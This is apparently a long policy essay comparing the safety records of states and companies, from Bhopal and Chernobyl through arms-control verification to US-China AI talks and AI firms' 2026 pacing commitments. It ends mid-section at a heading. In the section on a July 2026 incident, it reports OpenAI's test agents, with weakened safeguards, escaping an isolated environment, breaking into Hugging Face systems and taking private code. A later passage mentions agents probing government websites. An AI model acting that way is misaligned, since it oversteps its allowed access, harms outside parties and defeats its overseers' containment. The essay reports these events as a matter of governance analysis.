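On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business that ran the plant. Indian authorities have attributed about 5,300 deaths to the gas, and campaigners' estimates are several times higher. Several safety systems were switched off or out of order that night. The company's own engineers had warned of serious hazards at the plant in 1982, but their report became public only after the disaster. Union Carbide blamed sabotage and paid $470 million in 1989 to settle the Indian government's claims.

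Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia made the same chemical that leaked at Bhopal, but it had better safety equipment and stricter regulators. It had leaks too, but no disaster on the scale of Bhopal. The company was the same in both places, so its character can't explain the difference, but local regulation probably explains part of it.

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010. Nobody could hide the explosion, but people disputed how much oil was escaping from BP's well underneath. For weeks the official estimate was 5,000 barrels a day. BP had much higher internal estimates, and outside scientists reached similar figures in May after members of Congress pressed the company to release video from the seabed. Government scientists later put the flow at more than 50,000 barrels a day. In 2012 BP pleaded guilty to obstructing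 Congress over the estimates, among other crimes, and the spill has cost it more than $60 billion.

The federal agency that regulated safety on the rig also collected the government's income from offshore oil. The government split these jobs after the spill. Kalash worries about a state that both owns shares in AI companies and regulates them. This kind of conflict of interest is old, and it can arise even when the state owns no shares.

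By 2005, engineers at General Motors knew that the ignition switch in some of its cars could slip out of position and turn off the engine, which also disabled the airbags. The company rejected a fix as too expensive for the benefit. It began recalling the cars in February 2014, after a lawyer for the family of a woman who died in one discovered that GM had quietly changed the part. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. In 2015, GM admitted that it had concealed the defect from the safety regulator, and paid $900 million.

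The US government was GM's majority owner for more than a year of that period and sold its last shares two months before the recall. The officials managing the investment were trying to recover taxpayers' money, and there is no sign that they knew about the switch, as GM's engineers did. A public stake in OpenAI might be just as useless for discovering a hidden fault.

In the GM case, a court could order the company to hand over documents and make its engineers testify. Soviet citizens couldn't force the army to do either, and for decades Americans living near Hanford couldn't get the records they needed. Outsiders' legal power to demand evidence seems to matter more than whether the owner is public or private. A government that took over AI companies and classified their work would weaken that power, and so would a private company that persuaded Congress to protect it from lawsuits.

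### Why a list of disasters can't settle the question

The Soviet state owned all of the country's reactors, so any Soviet reactor accident would have happened under state ownership. The reactors also operated under a dictatorship with a weak regulator and a habit of secrecy, and nobody can separate the effects of these conditions from those of ownership by looking at Chernobyl alone. Électricité de France, which the French state controls, has run dozens of reactors for decades without a comparable accident. The only other nuclear accident with the same severity rating as Chernobyl happened in 2011 at a privately owned plant in Fukushima, Japan. Three years earlier, the company's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could rise well above the plant's defences, and managers had postponed acting on the finding.

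One extreme case can also reverse the comparison. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in China collapsed after a typhoon. Estimates of the deaths range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000, and the government kept the details secret for decades. Including Banqiao makes states look far more dangerous than the chemical industry. Adding tobacco, whose manufacturers concealed what they knew about cancer, makes companies look worse than states, although the Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker.

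Accidents that stay secret distort the comparison further. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state biological weapons programme since 1975, but describes it as nearly certain that there were others. Suppose states and companies each had 20 serious laboratory accidents, and 90% of the companies' accidents became public but only 40% of the states'. The public would know of 18 accidents at companies and 8 at state laboratories.

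Openness can also make an operator look worse. French nuclear operators report about 12,000 events a year to their regulator, including 600 to 800 that it considers significant for safety, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. Hardly any of them appear in the international database of nuclear incidents, so France would look far more dangerous to someone counting the French reports than to someone using the database.

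### Two industries that became much safer

Commercial flying is now very safe. According to the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett, a passenger's chance of dying fell from about one in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 to about one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Both states and private investors own airlines, and most countries require all airlines to follow detailed safety rules.

Several things encourage airlines and manufacturers to learn from each other's mistakes. News of a crash spreads widely and can frighten other airlines' passengers. Insurers charge more after losses. In the United States, an agency separate from the regulator investigates accidents, and its conclusions about the cause can't be used in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct it. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The regulator usually waives the penalty if the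 mistake was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days.

Even this system can fail when the regulator relies too heavily on the company it oversees. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the American regulator about the software involved, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion. Having several regulators helped, because China, the European Union and many other governments grounded the aircraft before the United States did.

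American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect their own plants, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, observe the work and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the heads of all the companies, so they know which of their peers are doing badly.

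The companies had a strong reason to take part, because another serious accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them hostages of each other. They also share liability for major accidents. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) reports that the Price-Anderson Act at the time required about $660 million of liability cover for each plant, most of it from a joint scheme in which every reactor owner would have to contribute after a major accident at any one plant. The companies also own a mutual insurer, which uses INPO's grades when setting its premiums.

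The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American industry's own safety body, is backed by the government's power to close a plant. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers were failing, and the company's top executives soon left. Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island, although this was partly due to new government rules.

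INPO's inspections haven't caught everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's operator later admitted that employees had given the regulator false information, and paid $28 million.

INPO would be difficult to copy for AI. When the power companies founded it, most had a local monopoly, so they lost little by showing each other how they worked. OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly and would lose much more by doing the same. They have no joint liability scheme that makes each pay for the other's accidents, and no federal agency licenses their data centres. A law could create such a scheme and a licensing agency. It could also cover a government project, since the publicly owned Tennessee Valley Authority belongs to INPO and answers to the same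 nuclear regulator as private companies.

### An AI company's accident in July 2026

OpenAI has had an accident that affected another organisation. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on 41 of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, which it ran in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

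OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. It published a technical report on 26 August, calling the break-in a "warning shot". It promised stricter limits on network access, better isolation for tests and closer monitoring, and said the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

OpenAI disclosed the accident two days after detecting it, which is very quick compared with GM or Hanford. But ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face had already issued a public alert about the break-in the week before, so OpenAI could have kept only its own part secret. The accident was also easier to admit because nobody had died. The six days between the end of the attack and OpenAI noticing it are more worrying, because a more dangerous system might have done a great deal of harm in that time. One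 company's response to one accident is also weak evidence of how its rivals would behave.

No government is known to have a project at the frontier, so there is no state record to compare with OpenAI's. If governments don't publish similar reports, they may have no such systems, their systems may have behaved well, or they may have classified the failures. The lack of reports is therefore not evidence of either safety or an accident.

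If a government laboratory's agents had broken into a foreign company in the same way, the company would probably still have noticed, as Hugging Face did. But the company's government might have mistaken the accident for a deliberate attack by another state, and the laboratory might have had to reveal a secret project to convince it otherwise.

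## How well states coordinate

If a government's AI agents broke into a rival's computers by accident, it would need a quick way to explain itself. The United States and the Soviet Union lacked one during the Cuban missile crisis. American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled giving his coded cables to a Western Union bicycle messenger and hoping he wouldn't stop on the way.

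In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because text gave translators time to be accurate and leaders time to think. The agreement did not limit weapons or require inspections, so neither side risked much by signing it.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the planes were only going to investigate, in case they thought the United States was about to join the war.

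### Missiles and germs

Weapons limits are harder to agree on than a hotline, because a country that obeys them while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no agreement. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers (silos on land and tubes on submarines). They counted launchers because satellites could photograph them, and each country promised not to hide its launchers or interfere with the other's satellites. But the agreement didn't limit warheads, and both countries' arsenals kept growing as they fitted more warheads to each missile.

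Later treaties allowed inspectors in. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 shorter-range missiles by 1991, and each side posted inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for thirteen years. New START, which took effect in 2011, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could choose a missile at short notice. The hosts then opened its nose but kept the warheads under covers, so the inspector could count them without learning how they worked.

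American officials judged inspections by whether they would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough to respond, and didn't expect them to catch every violation. Another 20 warheads add little to the threat for a country already facing 1,550, so the United States could tolerate some uncertainty. Each side also gained from the limits, because it could plan its own forces without assuming the worst about the other's.

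The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and negotiators had no reliable way to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. President Nixon had already ended the American programme, and many officials thought germs made poor weapons, so a ban seemed a small sacrifice. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and it broke the convention for years without being punished. Governments spent the late 1990s negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

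The missile treaties had two main parties and the biological convention has more than 180, but the number of members doesn't fully explain the difference in how well they have worked. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and its inspectors visit commercial factories as well as military sites. In 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined. Agreements are easier to reach among few parties, but compliance seems to depend more on whether inspectors have something definite to count and whether each party still wants the agreement.

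### Nuclear limits after New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, but the treaty's limits remained in force until it expired on 5 February 2026. No treaty now limits American and Russian long-range nuclear forces.

President Trump wants "a new, improved and modernized" nuclear treaty that includes China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has little reason to accept because it has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Beijing has long insisted that the other two make large cuts first.

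Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms control in Shenzhen, in southern China, on 19 November. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis-communication mechanism. The White House said the three powers would hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but they announced no limits on those weapons. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, told Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations.

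Adding a third party makes an arms treaty harder to negotiate and its limits harder to set. A cap of 1,550 warheads for everyone would let China more than double its arsenal, while a cap at China's present level would require the United States and Russia to give up almost nine-tenths of theirs. Separate caps would formally commit China to having fewer warheads than the other two. Japan accepted a similar arrangement in 1922, when it agreed to a smaller battle fleet than Britain and America, and in 1934 it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

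An AI treaty would face the same problem, because American companies have many more advanced chips than Chinese companies do. If both countries agreed not to add chips, the United States would keep its lead, so China would probably refuse. A limit on the size of any single training run would at least apply equally to both countries.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Chinese and American officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw such talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the United States concentrated on national security and AI governance. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included the agreement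 in their written accounts.

The official AI dialogue then lapsed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without one. Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

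The details came out of trade talks in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, also took charge of AI. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry counts an exchange between their teams that month as the first session. After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical apart from what they call the technology.

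| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both sides agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Human control, as discussed in Shenzhen | No major military operation without a person involved | AI should remain under human control |

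China's foreign ministry avoided an argument over Trump's term but didn't adopt it, in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The two governments differ more seriously over who else should have a say. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. That disagreement needn't stop the two countries from making a deal with each other, but it would make the deal harder to extend to anyone else.

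The incident channel is the closest thing to the 1963 hotline, and it would take similarly little to set up. Before the September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. But the American proposal doesn't define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. In November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details had not been settled.

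The channel would also be useless until somebody noticed an incident, and OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have discovered the attack before Washington had anything to report. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

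### The unwritten promise in Shenzhen

Before he travelled to Shenzhen, Bessent had set out larger aims for the dialogue, which Mint lists as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. Sharing test methods would probably be the easiest of these without exposing a model, though a method for finding a dangerous weakness could also help an attacker.

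On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The American government broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned such an agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't confirm a specific promise about military operations.

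Bessent's remarks leave it unclear which military decisions the agreement between Trump and Xi covers. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then speaks only of "major" actions. An air defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator might violate the first version but not the second.

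It is also unclear what a person would have to do. An officer who approves a list of a thousand targets in one minute is involved, but probably isn't exercising much judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. Biden and Xi's promise was narrower, but clearer about which decision it covered. Neither promise came with a way to check whether it was being kept.

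Trump then made a potentially more important announcement, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. A day earlier, he had told Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two statements are consistent if he objects to international bodies but not to a private understanding between Washington and Beijing. Other countries would then have to live with rules they had no part in making.

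### Neither government will slow down

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a commitment to slow AI development. In September, Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" that would help China win the race. China's leadership and state-backed media dismissed Dario Amodei's warnings as fearmongering intended to keep America ahead, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Each government suspected that a slowdown was a trick by the other. The language has since softened, particularly on the Chinese side, but Xi has offered to cooperate on risks and human control, not to slow down.

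The Trump administration is trying to slow China alone. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Bessent told CNBC that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead.

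Curbing chip exports to China before negotiating may make China more willing to accept limits, because it would expect to fall behind. It would also give the United States more time to use its lead for safety work. But the curbs encourage China to make its own chips, which would be harder for foreigners to count. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip America will license to them, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks Chinese chips are many years behind.

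### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Depending on what it limits, an AI agreement could be verifiable, like the missile treaties, or hard to verify, like the Biological Weapons Convention. Copies of a model are as hard to count as vials of bacteria, but inspectors might be able to count chips. Most verification proposals therefore start with hardware and work towards software.

Counting would begin at the factory, where manufacturers would give every advanced chip a unique ID and report who bought it. Owners would declare where each chip was, and inspectors would visit data centres to check. Suppose a cheat uses 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden training run, and inspectors can tell what any chip they examine has been doing. If they examine *m* chips at random, their chance of finding at least one used for the forbidden run is 1 − 0.99ᵐ. With 300 chips, that is about 95%.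 Random checks are attractive because the sample needn't grow with the size of the industry.

But random checks only cover registered chips. A country could leave some of its existing chips unregistered, smuggle in others, or make them in an undeclared factory. The register would have to begin with an inventory of millions of chips already in use, and each government would have reason to understate its count.

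Data centres provide a second check because large training runs are hard to hide. MacAskill's proposed limit for projects outside his consortium is 10²⁷ operations. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At that rate, finishing a run of that size in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100s. The chips, cooling and other equipment would draw around 400 megawatts, roughly two-fifths of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellite images can show the buildings, power lines and cooling plant that such a site needs.

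A data centre training a model looks much the same from above as one serving customers. Sensors on its power supply or internal network might distinguish the two, since large training runs usually need a lot of communication between chips. Governments could also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could run a finished model but the groups could not train a large new one together. A developer might get round this by finding ways to train with less communication. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers.

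Inspectors who want to know what a run produced need to look at the run itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that works roughly as follows:

1. During training, some chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that doesn't reveal the weights but would almost certainly change if they changed.
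2. The developer keeps the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector asks for the stage of training that matches a recorded fingerprint.
4. The developer or a trusted third party repeats that stage and checks that the result fits.

A developer would then find it hard to pass off a large run as a smaller one, because the fingerprints wouldn't match the false records. But small differences in how chips round numbers can change the result, so inspectors would have to allow some variation, though not enough for a developer to hide cheating.

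Someone also has to handle the data and weights during the check. Under New START, covers on the warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design, and an AI inspection would need something similar. One possibility is a sealed computer that repeats part of the training run and reports only whether the run followed the rules. But each government would suspect the other of tampering with the computer. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible security flaws, including remote tracking and shutdown, in a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

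Rival governments have not yet used any of these methods to enforce an agreement on AI, and each method would reveal information a rival could use.

| Method | What remains untested | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Whether inspectors could find chips that owners never declared | How much computing power the country has, and where to attack it |
| Monitoring data centres | Whether sensors could tell training from other work when the operator is trying to disguise it | When a developer is preparing a new model, and how busy its services are |
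| Inspecting training runs | Whether the checks work on the largest runs, with equipment both governments trust | Possibly the model's design, data and weights, unless the equipment hides them |
| Interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers | Whether employees in either country would dare to speak | Who knows the most, and whom to recruit as a spy |

Timing would matter as much as accuracy. Suppose a forbidden run lasts 100 days and each inspection has a 50% chance of finding it. Three inspections during the run would give an 88% chance of catching it before it finishes, while one would give a 50% chance. New START's inspectors could work more slowly because a few extra warheads wouldn't have changed the balance, whereas one undiscovered AI system might. In the earlier model of a repeated bargain, slow detection cancelled out the advantage of having only two parties.

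A limit on training runs would also become less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, a limit of 10²⁷ operations would have to fall to about 10²⁶ after two years to have the same effect. Governments would have to keep renegotiating the limit, and smaller runs are harder to detect. Developers could also improve a model after its main training run, much as the superpowers added warheads to missiles whose launchers they had agreed to limit.

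### One signature, and who stands behind it

A government that signs an agreement can make every developer on its territory obey it. In June 2026, the American government got two of Anthropic's models taken offline within hours, and a Chinese order could stop Z.ai from publishing the weights of its next model. An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover nearly all frontier AI companies. Washington has so far been reluctant to use this power to slow development, and its September accord with American AI companies is voluntary.

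An American president can't easily bind the next one. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but the next president is free to drop it. Barack Obama made the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran without a treaty vote, and Trump left it in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them the following year. Presidents can leave ratified treaties too, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Still, limits sometimes last without ratification. The US Senate never approved the 1979 treaty on long-range missiles, but both superpowers kept roughly to its main limits for several years.

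The AI understandings of 2026 depend heavily on Trump and Xi. The Straits Times reported that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump has about two years left in office. The talks also depend on the trade negotiations that produced them, and the current trade truce runs out in January. China suspended climate talks with the United States in 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in 2024 over American arms sales to the island. If Beijing treats AI as another part of the wider relationship, it could suspend AI talks too. On the other hand, two officials who handle both trade and AI can offer something in one field for a concession in the other.

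With no authority above them, each government would have to respond to the other's cheating itself. Exposing a violation sometimes works. In 1983, American satellites discovered a Soviet radar that broke the treaty on missile defences, and in 1989, after years of denials, Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Six years would be far too long if the violation were a training run for superintelligence.

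Military secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle. Both governments want AI for their armed forces, and they may insist on exempting those projects from inspection. Each government would then have to trust that the other was not using the exemption to hide forbidden work. The missile treaties overcame a similar problem by letting inspectors onto military bases to count objects without examining them closely, but an inspector may need to know what an AI system is learning to do. Moving frontier AI from companies to guarded military sites would make such inspections even harder.

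## How well companies coordinate

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has promised to slow AI development, but the heads of four leading American AI companies said in September 2026 that the industry should. Companies have some advantages over governments in reaching an agreement to slow down. Their engineers know each other and use similar methods, and a company has fewer military secrets to hide than a government. But American law restricts agreements between competitors, and a company can't punish a rival that breaks an agreement.

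### From a staff letter to a White House accord

In July 2026, before their bosses had acted, senior staff at several leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones.

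Dario Amodei took up the phrase on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei feared that a similar swarm of more capable agents might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

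He proposed three measures:

1. Each company lets a permanent team of outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees, as supervisors already do at some banks. They check training as well as finished models, and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

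Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. He wanted a law requiring them to do the same. Because laws take time, he also urged companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all replied approvingly the same day. Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would admit evaluators too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal*, 2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. The four rivals had agreed on a direction, but none had accepted a limit on its own research.

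Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to keep. Companies gain less from cheating when others catch it quickly, and an evaluator working inside OpenAI might notice a forbidden training run within days. But this would help Anthropic only if the evaluator could report it to them, and OpenAI won't want its plans passed to a competitor. Evaluators could address this by publicly reporting only whether a company was keeping to the limits.

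Six companies signed the voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It covers internal controls, auditors and board committees, but not the pace of development. Government officials met the signatories again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists two other promises. The companies are to announce by the end of December how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January. The independent committee that reviews each company's compliance will consist of that company's own board members, and the companies promised only to "aim" to have it meet on time.

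### What each company did alone

Most of the slowing so far has come from one company's decisions about its own models. OpenAI paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In late September, after some of its agents had probed government websites, it stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards, the Associated Press reported. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, adds that OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model at the end of that month.

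Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It pushed back the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It could extend the delay if its safety and security work isn't good enough by then. Smaller research projects are continuing. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

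The best open-weight model trailed the frontier on cyber tasks by six to seven months, and the six-week delay is about a fifth of that. Anthropic can therefore accept the delay without losing its lead over Chinese developers, but OpenAI is a much closer rival.

Anthropic will also test a waiting period. For 14 days after finishing training on a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work. This would give human researchers time to study the new model before the company uses it to build the next one. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

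Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's Claude models will follow once AI starts to improve itself without human help. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said would make a large difference. The real delay would be smaller if people could do much of the same research during the wait, or if an older model could do it nearly as well.

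Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, and that both companies say they meant to moderate their work, not stop it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the promise to let evaluators in but thinks the companies haven't fully kept it, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

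| Measure | Who has adopted it | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Anthropic and OpenAI, each by its own promise | Under way at Anthropic, but thezvi thinks access is narrower than promised |
| Later start to training | Anthropic | Moved from November to January, possibly later |
| Wait before a model helps to build its successor | Anthropic | 14 days, as an experiment |
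| Cancelled release | OpenAI | Announced in September |
| Internal controls and outside audits | The six companies in the White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January |
| Common rules for testing and reporting | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Planned |
| Joint limit on the pace of progress | Nobody | No agreement |

One company's good practice can spread without an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says other companies almost always become interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. But thezvi suspects that some candidates name a practice to please their new employer. The method probably works better for publishing a risk report than for postponing a training run, because a researcher who wants to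 work on the best models may prefer the company that didn't postpone.

The formal models described earlier differ on whether such examples help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan, but only if the company makes a convincing commitment. Anthropic's measures don't meet that condition yet, since Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### A standards body that is still a plan

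Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a permanent organisation to set common standards, with the proposed name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* describes four planned tasks: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing rules for reporting safety incidents, spelling out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. SAFA's planners hadn't decided whether it should also test models itself, which a Commerce Department centre already does.

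The companies had wanted to set up a regulator with the government. The White House drafted an executive order for one but let it stall after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected in public. It then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. There is no public sign that they founded it in October or since, so it has no record to judge. Amodei reviewed the autumn's progress at the start of his November essay and mentioned the evaluators and the White House accord, but no new standards body.

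*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority, SAFA, is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers or expel them from the business because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades shares for the public to join, and because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Unlike INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, SAFA would have no regulator backing it, and a developer it expelled could keep training models.

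### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

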